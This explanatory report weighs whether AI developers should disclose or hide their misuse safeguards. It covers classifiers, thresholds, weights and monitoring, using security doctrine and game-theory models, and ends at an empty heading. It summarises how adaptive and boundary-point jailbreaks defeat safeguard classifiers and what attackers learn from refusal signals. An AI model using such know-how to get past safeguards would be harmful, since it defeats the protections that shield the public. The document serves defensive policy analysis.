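# Secrecy and disclosure of AI misuse defenses when attackers adapt

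## What developers hide, and from whom

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large language models on their own machines and sell access over the internet to customers, who send text and get text back. A model that can explain a toxicity study to a pharmacologist may also be able to help a poisoner, and one that finds software flaws for maintainers can also find them for thieves. Developers therefore use safeguards, meaning any measures that stop a model from helping with misuse, including training the model to refuse, running separate classifiers over the traffic, monitoring, and banning accounts. People who want the forbidden help look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

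Developers also have to decide how much to say about these defenses. A published description helps attackers plan, but it also helps customers understand why a request failed and gives researchers and governments something to check. Developers have described some parts of their defenses in detail and said little about others.

### The path of one request

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes access safeguards, which control who can use a model, system safeguards, which apply to people who already have access, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective as new jailbreaks appear. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it limited access to Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

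Once inside, the request meets a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write the usual arrangement down as two scores and two thresholds. An input classifier gives the request *q* a score *f(q)* between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold *s*, the model produces an answer *m(q)*, and an output classifier gives that answer a score *g(m(q))*. The user receives the answer only if

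*f(q)* < *s* and *g(m(q))* < *t*,

where *t* is the output threshold. Otherwise the user gets a refusal or an empty reply.

The model between the two classifiers is also trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

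Deployed systems are more complicated than the two-threshold picture. In Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ design, a probe that needs very little computing screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text). The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them itself, and that classifier reads the request and the answer together. Since a false alarm uses only some extra computing, the developer can let the probe raise them freely. The full system requires roughly 1% more computing, compared with 23.7% more for the previous generation.

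When a classifier flags a request, the system can respond in several ways, some less visible to the user than others. At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user it had done so. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes response steering, in which the system adds instructions to the text that the model reads alongside the user's request. The user still gets an answer, which need not reveal that a classifier fired.

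Monitoring continues after the model answers. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyzes the summaries for patterns that look harmful only in aggregate. This is a form of batch-level monitoring, which examines many requests or accounts together. For Fable 5 and models of similar strength, the company keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that are visible only in aggregate. Staff may then warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, describes a wider range of refusals for users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same words and get different answers, which makes it harder for either to work out the general rule.

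### Seven things a developer can keep secret

A developer can publish or withhold each of the following separately.

- That a safeguard exists. An attacker who has never heard of batch-level monitoring has no reason to hide from it.
- Its architecture, meaning which components there are, in what order they run and what each one reads. Anthropic published the two-stage design described above.
- Its written rules. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block.
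- Its thresholds, the scores at which it blocks.
- Its weights, the learned numbers that produce the scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard among current safeguard classifiers. Both have public weights, so an attacker can study a copy at home without sending the developer a single request.
- The fact that it has just acted. Refusals, error codes, notices of fallback and even delays are all refusal signals, and an attacker can learn from any of them. Anthropic withheld this information for one safeguard on Fable 5 and then, as Fortune (2026) reported, apologized and made it visible.
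- Its known holes. When Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers++, it described two broad families of attack that had worked on the earlier version.

These secrets differ in how long they can last and how hard they are to replace once exposed. An input filter's existence becomes obvious at the first refusal, while weights stay hidden unless someone steals or reconstructs them. A developer can change a threshold quickly, but new rules take longer. For a revision of Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining. Ease of replacement matters because under Kerckhoffs's principle, the classic argument against relying on secret designs, a system may have one secret, provided it is small and easy to change.

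### What the attacker can see

Security researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge, including of the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and may be able only to send inputs and see results. Grey-box attackers fall in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST wrote these definitions for predictive systems, which include safeguard classifiers.

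By this standard, an attacker who has read Anthropic's technical posts has grey-box knowledge of its classifiers. The black-box category also needs subdividing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers who see the system's numerical scores from those who see only the final output. McKenzie and colleagues add a distinction they call separability, which is whether the attacker can query each component alone, can only tell which component blocked a request, or can only tell that the system as a whole refused. A developer who returns a different error for each layer discloses something about the architecture, perhaps unintentionally.

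An adaptive attacker changes method in response to what they know or learn about the defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses with methods tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. This is strong evidence that tests with a fixed list of old jailbreaks overstate how well a defense works. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because these attackers had large amounts of computing power as well as tailored methods, and earlier attackers had neither. Nasr and colleagues state that they wanted to find out whether a defense works and did not study how hard it is to break.

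### Why a stricter filter blocks more honest users

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. False positives are unavoidable when a nurse and a poisoner could ask the same question, because the classifier's input is mostly the question. Lowering the classifier's threshold for blocking stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that resemble them.

Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, a filter with a small error rate can still block many legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives ten million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests stops 5,000 of them, or fifty for every harmful request, even if it catches every attack. Anthropic measured that rate over a month of running Constitutional Classifiers++ on one of its models. The first generation had raised refusals of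 harmless queries by 0.38%, which would be 38,000 in the same example. Academic experiments often allow far higher rates. McKenzie and colleagues set every defense they compared to refuse 15% of benign queries, a rate they call impractically high, so their defenders had an advantage that no commercial service could have.

Developers sometimes accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the classifier blocks anyway. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch it blocked almost all biology queries. For two months, students with homework and patients with lab results got answers from a weaker model because the company could not yet block dangerous biology requests more narrowly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that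 the summer revision cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in testing, though virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

The margin leaves room for small failures. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak gets the attacker only into the margin, while a narrow harmful one unlocks some specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry about this kind most because an attacker can reuse it for every step of a project or pass it to others. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers in a bug bounty (a program that pays people to find flaws) spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

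### Who learns from a disclosure

Attackers, ordinary users, outside researchers, rival developers and governments all read what a developer publishes, and the same document can help some of them and harm others.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, in four categories that run from prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, to benign use, such as debugging. The list tells security analysts that the model will not develop exploits for now, and that a blocked request for log analysis is probably an error worth reporting. Researchers can compare the classifiers' behavior with their stated purpose, and government officials can ask why an item is in a particular category. Attackers learn which kinds of request the developer intends to block, and so which ones to disguise. It is hard to tell from the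 document alone how much this helps attackers who could have found out by trying different requests.

Rival developers are an awkward audience because they can be partners or opponents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working with Anthropic on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. But Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. One of Fable 5's classifiers is there to stop distillation, and a full account of how it works would be most useful to the companies it is meant to stop.

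Developers can get around the problem by disclosing more to some people than to others. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute accepts that not every party needs every commercially sensitive detail. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British security think tank RUSI, recommends black-box, grey-box and white-box as standard terms for the access that outside evaluators receive. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real adversary to have. Private disclosure does little to help ordinary users whose requests have just failed, or researchers whom no developer has vetted.

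### Two questions for the evidence

Whether secrecy is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on how much knowing the defense helps an attacker and how long the attacker would take to learn the same things anyway. Secrecy inconveniences honest people for little benefit if the knowledge barely helps attackers or if they can acquire it in an afternoon. It is most justified when the knowledge would help attackers a lot, they would need a long time to acquire it, and the developer uses that time. Delaying attackers can be a reasonable goal. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and says it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

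*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) shows how little an attacker may need to see. Its automated method uses only whether the classifier flagged each query, yet it produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Hiding the weights and thresholds did not prevent this. It may well have made the attack slower and more expensive, but that needs to be measured separately.

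Answering both questions takes more than one kind of evidence. Security doctrine comes from long experience, mostly with locks, ciphers and software, so applying it to learned filters requires an argument that they are similar enough. Game models show when hiding a defense is worthwhile, given assumptions about what each side wants and can observe. Theorems can bound the number of queries an attacker needs to learn a hidden rule, provided that the rule has the form the theorem assumes.

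Controlled experiments come closest to measuring how much attackers gain from knowing about a defense, because they can hold the defense fixed and change what the attacker sees. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, an automated attacker revises its prompt over up to ten attempts. In an extra run, the attacker can't see the model's replies and learns only that each attempt failed. This run tests the value of feedback but not the value of knowing the design. Timed attacks on commercial systems give realistic figures for how long an attack takes and what it costs, but they rarely include a matched attacker who knew more. The one public case of a developer hiding a safeguard's action and then reversing course shows how users reacted, but it has no comparison group. Published safeguard documents and reporting arrangements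 record what developers choose to reveal and to whom. They are evidence of the developers' judgment, but only indirect evidence of whether that judgment is right.

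## Arguments from cryptography and computer security

The standard argument against secret defenses began with military ciphers. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in January 1883, when the French army still used code dictionaries that its officers had to keep out of enemy hands. He set six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely:

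1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematics.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, so that its capture by the enemy causes no trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it when they like.
4. It must work by telegraph.
5. One person must be able to carry and operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

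Security engineers now use the name Kerckhoffs's principle for the requirement that a system stay secure after the enemy captures it. They usually state it more broadly, saying that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a small, replaceable key.

### Why the secret should be a key

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the apparatus, such as tables, dictionaries and machines. Everyone who writes in cipher needs a copy, so the enemy could capture one in any engagement, even if every officer is loyal. Commanders scattered across a campaign also can't replace their dictionaries at will. A key that an officer can memorize is harder to capture and easier to change. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy.

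Kerckhoffs also answered an early version of the argument that secrecy is useful because it delays attackers. Some officials held that a field order had to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough. He replied that some messages must stay secret for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key, and he thought it unwise to count on frequent key changes in the middle of a long campaign. A universal jailbreak creates the same problem for an AI developer, because the delay ends with the first success and later uses take the attacker almost no effort until the developer changes the defense.

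Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explicitly assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that "the enemy knows the system being used", including the probability of each key. He expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system, and answered that if they are unsure which of three ciphers the sender used, the choice of cipher can count as part of the key. He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

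Shannon showed that a key wears out with use as well. Each intercepted letter rules out some keys, and for ordinary ciphers only one solution remains after roughly

*H(K)* / *D*

letters, where *H(K)* measures the number of possible keys on a logarithmic scale and *D* is the redundancy of the language per letter. For a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, about 30 letters are enough. So how long a secret lasts depends on its size and on how much each observation gives away.

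Kerckhoffs's principle restricts what a designer may rely on, though people often read it as a ban on all secrecy. An army can classify its cipher and still follow the principle, provided the cipher would remain secure if exposed. Shannon's own paper began as a confidential report. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws the general lesson that any secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, complain that people often forget the need for easy replacement. That requirement may be the hardest for safeguard classifiers to meet.

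### Swire's conditions for disclosure

Soldiers have their own slogan, "loose lips sink ships", which contradicts the computer scientists' "no security through obscurity". Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, thought both were often wrong, as he wrote in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). His model asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes the article, which names four cases:

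| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they would have learned anyway. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains this with the example of a pit covered by leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but badly against later ones if the first survives or has friends watching. A defender can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. Trespassers can pass a hidden camera, by contrast, many times without noticing it.

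According to the draft, secrecy is most useful when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and don't share what they learn. The value of secrecy also depends on whether outside scrutiny would improve the defense over time.

Attackers can make many attempts against a commercial language model, because another prompt costs very little and a banned attacker can often open another account. But they have to work on the developer's machines, which is unusual in computer security. Aitel (2004), a security professional who criticized Swire's paper on the Full Disclosure mailing list, pointed out that "attacking" a program normally means studying one's own copy. The researcher can restart that copy from any earlier state, so traps inside it are useless. He acknowledged web applications as one of the few exceptions, and a hosted safeguard classifier is another. The developer sees every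 probe, can charge for it and can close the account. A classifier with public weights, such as Llama Guard, has none of these protections.

How much attackers learn depends on the safeguard. A refusal is like the pit, since the attacker sees it happen, while batch-level monitoring is more like the camera. Attackers may infer that monitoring exists when their accounts disappear, but they don't necessarily learn which requests exposed them. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a review of the model on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack warned that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn per try. Defenders who guess too low will wrongly believe that an attack needs weeks. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard. The warning applies well to classifiers, since Davies and colleagues built universal jailbreaks using only allow-or-block answers, which seem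 to reveal almost nothing.

Attackers also gain an advantage by sharing what they learn. Swire compares hackers to video game players who post walkthroughs within days of a release. A jailbreak written in ordinary text is at least as easy to share as a walkthrough.

A hosted classifier differs most from ordinary software in how it is repaired. Swire thought disclosure was most valuable when many third parties must each install a fix and the maker can't reach them privately. If Microsoft told millions of Outlook users how to patch a flaw, hackers would find out too. An AI developer can change its classifier once, and every customer gets the new version. Outsiders who find jailbreaks can't retrain the classifier themselves, so most of the repair may require only a private report to the developer.

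The parts of a safeguard therefore belong in different boxes of Swire's table. The existence of an input filter is close to public domain. Weights and monitoring methods seem to belong in the military box. Written rules fall under information sharing, since disclosing them helps both attackers and honest users. This sorting is a judgment, and someone who thinks attackers can quickly infer the written rules would put them in the open-source box instead.

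### Whether openness gets flaws fixed

Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argue that hiding flaws makes them less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Hackers gain status by sharing what they find, so knowledge of a flaw spreads among them while the professionals who might fix it stay silent. Bellovin and Bush give the example of a weakness in the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. They think silence about the weakness probably delayed cryptographic protection for the system. They still favor giving manufacturers a short early warning before publication. Their paper is only a few pages long and rests on this one case. It also concerns known flaws, so it is more relevant to hiding a jailbreak that someone has found than to hiding a threshold.

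Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, took a more mathematical approach and showed that, under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He presented this result in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and again in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

Suppose bug number *i* survives *t* hours of random testing with probability *e*^(−*E*ᵢ*t*), where *E*ᵢ is how readily it turns up. In a large system whose makers remove bugs as they find them, the chance that the next test causes a failure is then about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Now suppose that closing the system makes bugs λ times harder to find. If this slows only the attacker, the attacker's rate of success falls to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the defenders worked under the same handicap, their *t* hours removed only as many bugs as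 *t*/λ hours of open testing would have. More bugs remain, the attacker finds them more slowly, and the two effects cancel:

(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*.

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

An AI developer's staff can test a classifier with full access to the weights, which attackers lack. Anderson thought insiders' testing made little difference for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source code would soon do far more testing than the insiders had. A developer that automates attacks on its own classifier could do a much larger share of the testing and so keep some of the advantage λ, which makes Anderson's model more favorable to secrecy than its best-known result suggests.

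The proof also assumes that bugs are independent and that defenders fix each one when they find it. These assumptions may be too optimistic even for ordinary software. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If fixing flaws barely reduces the number left, disclosure does little for defenders and still gives attackers information they can use.

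Anderson's calculation shows why depletion can be so slow. If a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one will succeed in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours has roughly one chance in a thousand of having found that bug first. A filter that must judge every possible phrasing of a dangerous question plausibly resembles this system, though nobody has counted its errors in this way.

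### What would a classifier's key be?

Hall and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI researchers can learn from this history. They recommend stating which threats a system does not protect against, inviting outside scrutiny, and building institutions the public can trust when it can neither understand nor avoid a technology. They also see differences between AI and computer security. In AI the training data shapes how the system works, so publishing one may expose the other. People can also game a system once they know the measure it uses, and Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue for this problem in security research. They mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because its flaws are similarly hard to fix. Their subject is transparency in AI generally, so applying their work to misuse filters takes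 further argument.

A cipher cleanly separates a public method from a secret key. Changing the key makes the old one useless, and an attacker who knows only the method has little choice but to try an enormous number of keys. A learned classifier has no obvious separation of this kind. It places every request on one side or the other of a decision boundary, and an attacker trying to locate that boundary learns more about it from each answer.

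Publishing the boundary of a perfect filter would do little harm, because attackers would learn only that the filter blocks every harmful request. Hiding the boundary of a real filter helps the developer by concealing the filter's mistakes, the places where the learned boundary departs from the intended one. Even the developer doesn't have a full list of these mistakes. Unlike a cipher key, the boundary matters to honest customers, who need to know roughly where it runs to get their work done.

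Weights are the most obvious candidate for a key because they are secret and a developer can replace them. But they are large, and replacing them is slow if it involves new rules and data. Anthropic's revision of its biology classifier, for example, took several weeks. Retraining on the same data from a different random start would be quicker, but the new classifier would probably share many of the old one's mistakes because it learned from the same examples. Much of an attacker's earlier work would then remain useful, which changing a key should prevent. Experiments are needed to measure how much would survive retraining.

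A filter's threshold is a single number that a developer can change in minutes, but it has few usable values. Suppose a filter blocks requests that score above 0.5, and the developer can't set the threshold below 0.4 without too many false positives or above 0.6 without missing too many attacks. A harmful request that scores 0.1 gets through at every usable setting, because moving the threshold within that range affects only requests that score between 0.4 and 0.6.

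Choosing a classifier at random is the misuse defense that comes closest to using a cryptographic key. A developer could train several classifiers and randomly pick one for each request or account. This fits Shannon's framework, in which the enemy may know the probability of each choice but not the outcome, so the developer could publish the probabilities and keep the selection secret. But a cipher can have more keys than any computer could try, while a developer can afford to train and run only a handful of good classifiers. If a jailbreak beats one classifier in ten and the system picks again for each request, an attacker who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Picking once per account stops the attacker from simply retrying, but lets them study a single fixed classifier. Either way, the developer must pay to maintain the whole set, and its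 weakest classifier limits the protection.

None of the three functions like a cryptographic key. To fully meet Kerckhoffs's standard, a classifier would have to withstand attackers with white-box access, and the high attack success rates reported by Nasr and colleagues suggest that few published defenses come close. Developers are therefore choosing among imperfect filters, some of which are easier to study than others.

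### Obscurity as one layer among several

In the best case for hiding parts of such a filter, secrecy supplements other protections, since nobody should rely on it alone. Hall and colleagues grant that attackers may well find a system harder to break if its designer builds in the best available protections and then keeps the design private. Making attackers work out the design first does not make the filter less robust.

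Adding a layer of defense can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. If an attempt has a one in ten chance of passing each of *n* independent layers, it passes them all with probability 10^(−*n*), so one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models cyberattacks by AI agents that vary their attempts or learn from them, and finds that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can offset very large increases in the scale of attacks. Secrecy is not quite this kind of layer, because once one attacker works out a hidden rule and posts it, the protection from keeping it secret disappears against all attackers at once.

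Even temporary protection has value. Crypto-Gram (2001), the newsletter of the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes a "window of exposure", the area under a graph of danger against time. Advocates of secrecy and of disclosure both want to shrink that area but disagree about how. With ordinary software, the danger never reaches zero because many users don't install patches. A hosted classifier avoids this problem, so a developer that uses the months of secrecy to find and fix its worst failures could benefit more from the delay than a software vendor would.

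This argument for secrecy is fairly strong, but it depends on the developer doing that work. Critics reply that secrecy also hides weaknesses from the defender. Anderson describes the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs, which had existed for some 20 years but which few people outside the payment industry had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The earlier lack of published attacks had given the banks very little evidence about whether the processors were secure.

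The French war ministry learned in a similar way that one of its ciphers was weak. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded dispatch that arrived on a Sunday, when the official who handled ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try to read the message without it. His son succeeded within hours.

A developer can attack its own classifier without waiting for such an accident. But Anderson notes that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders, and that software that seems reliable after one person has tested it for a long time may fail quickly when someone else uses it. He also found that vendors tended to keep quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act. In one case his team gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was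 to blame.

Commercial motives make secrecy harder to judge from outside. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up to his model, separates secrecy that protects a system from secrecy that protects a market position. Swire argued in a 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power will tend to hide more than is good for society. An AI developer may have both motives for withholding a document, and customers can't easily tell which was decisive.

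Giving selected outsiders full access under a confidentiality agreement partly answers the criticism of secrecy. They can look for weaknesses that the developer's staff missed, and attackers learn nothing unless someone leaks. Kerckhoffs's objection to the code dictionary applies here to a lesser degree, because every tester who holds a copy of the weights is one more person who could lose it, and the developer can't quickly issue a replacement.

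## Game models of an attacker who sees part of the defense

A developer that picks a filter at random can publish the odds of each pick and keep only the outcome secret. Game theorists have studied this kind of arrangement for decades, mostly for airports and patrols, and their models can be used to measure the value of each piece of secrecy. Suppose a developer can run either of two filters on a request, and attackers can choose between two attacks. The table gives the probability that each attack succeeds.

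| | Filter A running | Filter B running |
|---|---|---|
| Attack *a* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attack *b* | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If attackers know that the developer always runs A, they use attack *b* and succeed 50% of the time. If they know it always runs B, they use attack *a* and succeed 60% of the time. Suppose instead that the developer tosses a fair coin for each request to choose between A and B, and tells everyone so but hides the result of each toss. Attack *a* then succeeds with probability ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.35, and attack *b* with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35. The developer does best when it runs A and attackers wrongly expect B, because they then use attack *a* and succeed only 10% of the time.

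A defender's mixed strategy is the set of probabilities with which it picks among defenses, and the draw is the defense it picks in a given case. People who argue about "revealing the defense" often leave unclear which of these they mean, and the difference is large. An attacker who learns the draw as well as the probabilities can choose the better attack every time and succeeds with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55. That is worse for the developer than announcing filter A and never changing it.

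### Stackelberg and Nash equilibrium

A Stackelberg game is one in which a player commits to a strategy first and the other responds after seeing the commitment, fully or in part. Let *x* be the defender's mixed strategy, *y* the attacker's choice of attack, and *U*_d(*x*, *y*) and *U*_a(*x*, *y*) the average payoffs to defender and attacker. The attacker answers each *x* with a best response *y*(*x*), so that

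*U*_a(*x*, *y*(*x*)) ≥ *U*_a(*x*, *y*) for every *y*.

The defender foresees this and commits to the strategy *x*\* for which

*U*_d(*x*\*, *y*(*x*\*)) ≥ *U*_d(*x*, *y*(*x*)) for every *x*.

The pair is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The usual version assumes that an attacker with several equally good attacks picks the one the defender prefers. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that this assumption is mostly a technical convenience, since the defender can usually shift the odds slightly to make that attack strictly better for the attacker.

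If the attacker can't see the commitment, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies (*x*, *y*) in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender in a Nash equilibrium treats the attacker's behavior as fixed, while the defender in a Stackelberg equilibrium accounts for how the attack would change with *x*.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proved that in finite two-player games, a defender who can commit to a strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. The main reason is that the defender can always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy, and may find a better one.

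### Publishing the odds of a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The filter game is zero-sum if the attacker cares only about getting through and the developer only about preventing it. (The developer also cares about false positives, but if both filters block equally many honest requests, that cost is the same whatever it does.)

The coin toss guarantees the developer that no attack succeeds more than 35% of the time. The attacker can also guarantee a 35% success rate by using attack *a* three times in eight and attack *b* five times in eight. This mix succeeds equally often against filter A (⅜ × 0.1 + ⅝ × 0.5) and filter B (⅜ × 0.6 + ⅝ × 0.2), so the attacker needs to know the table but not how the developer chooses. Publishing the odds therefore can't raise the success rate above 35%, and hiding them can't lower it below 35% against a competent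 attacker. The same holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Xu (2016) notes in *The Mysteries of Security Games* that all the standard equilibrium concepts give the same payoffs in these games.

Hiding the odds can therefore help only against attackers who make mistakes, and the gain may be tiny. Suppose an attacker has seen a single past draw and assumes the next will be the same. If the developer runs A with probability *x*, the attack succeeds with probability

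*x*(0.2 + 0.3*x*) + (1 − *x*)(0.6 − 0.5*x*) = 0.6 − 0.9*x* + 0.8*x*².

The best choice is *x* = 0.5625, which lowers the attacker's success rate to 0.347. A developer who knew exactly how naive the attacker was would therefore prevent only three more successful attacks per thousand attempts than one who published a policy of flipping a fair coin.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, proved a general version for security games, in which a defender spreads *m* guards over many targets and an attacker picks one target. They compared a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker with one who knows that the attacker has seen only *k* past draws. In a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the second defender's advantage is at most of order

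√(ln(*mdk*) / *k*),

where *d* is the number of targets one guard can cover. For a single guard covering a single target, their proof puts the advantage below about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000.

They also found an exception that may matter for AI filters. When the guards can cover vastly more targets than there are observations, hiding the odds can improve the defender's outcome by half the range between its worst and best outcomes. For ten observations, their construction needs guards that can cover about 92,000 targets. That is unrealistic for an airport, but a filter covers far more phrasings than that.

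### Why a visible defense can deter

Most real conflicts aren't zero-sum, which means publishing a defense can help the defender. Suppose the developer in the example can also keep a team that traces the people behind failed attacks. Keeping the team lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05, and a successful attack lowers it by 1. The attacker gains 1 from a success and loses 1 if traced after a failure.

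If the attacker knows about the team, an attempt is worth 0.35 × 1 − 0.65 × 1 = −0.30, so the attacker stays away and the developer loses only the team's cost of 0.05. If the developer keeps the team secret, the attacker expects to gain 0.35 and attacks, and the developer loses 0.40 on average, including the team's cost. A secret team is worse than none, because tracing people afterwards doesn't undo the attacks that succeeded.

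The example also shows why deterrence requires commitment. Once attackers have decided what to do, the team saves the developer nothing, so a developer that treats their behavior as fixed will always want to disband it. In the only Nash equilibrium, the developer has no team and the attackers attack. The developer gets the better outcome only if attackers believe it will keep paying for the team anyway.

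That belief is fragile in theory. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in how the second player observes the first player's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. For example, attackers might learn about the tracing team through rumors that are right 99% of the time. If they were certain that the team existed, they would dismiss any rumor of its closure as an error. But then the developer could close the team, save the money and suffer no attacks. Attackers can work this out, so they can't remain certain.

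van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the argument depends on considering only strategies without randomness. If players can randomize, there is always an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. In the tracing example, the developer keeps the team with probability 0.99, and attackers act on about 15% of the rumors that it has closed. That is just often enough to make closing it unprofitable, and the developer's average loss is barely above 0.05. The noise doesn't have to be as low as 1%. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated every equilibrium of Bagwell's own example and found that one with a high probability of commitment exists whenever the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

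The bad equilibrium still exists alongside the good one, so theory alone doesn't settle which to expect. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) paid economics students in Berlin to play a similar game, set in a simplified market with two firms. At each noise level, 20 first movers played five rounds against changing opponents. With 1% noise, the number who chose the commitment rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. This supports van Damme and Hurkens, at least for players who get several rounds to learn and know the exact error rate. Attackers who read a developer's blog post don't know that rate.

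Later theory has been mostly reassuring too. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with almost any payoffs, at least one outcome reached under perfect observation survives a little noise. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the second player can pay for a clearer view, and at least one equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment.

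### Reputation for what outsiders can check

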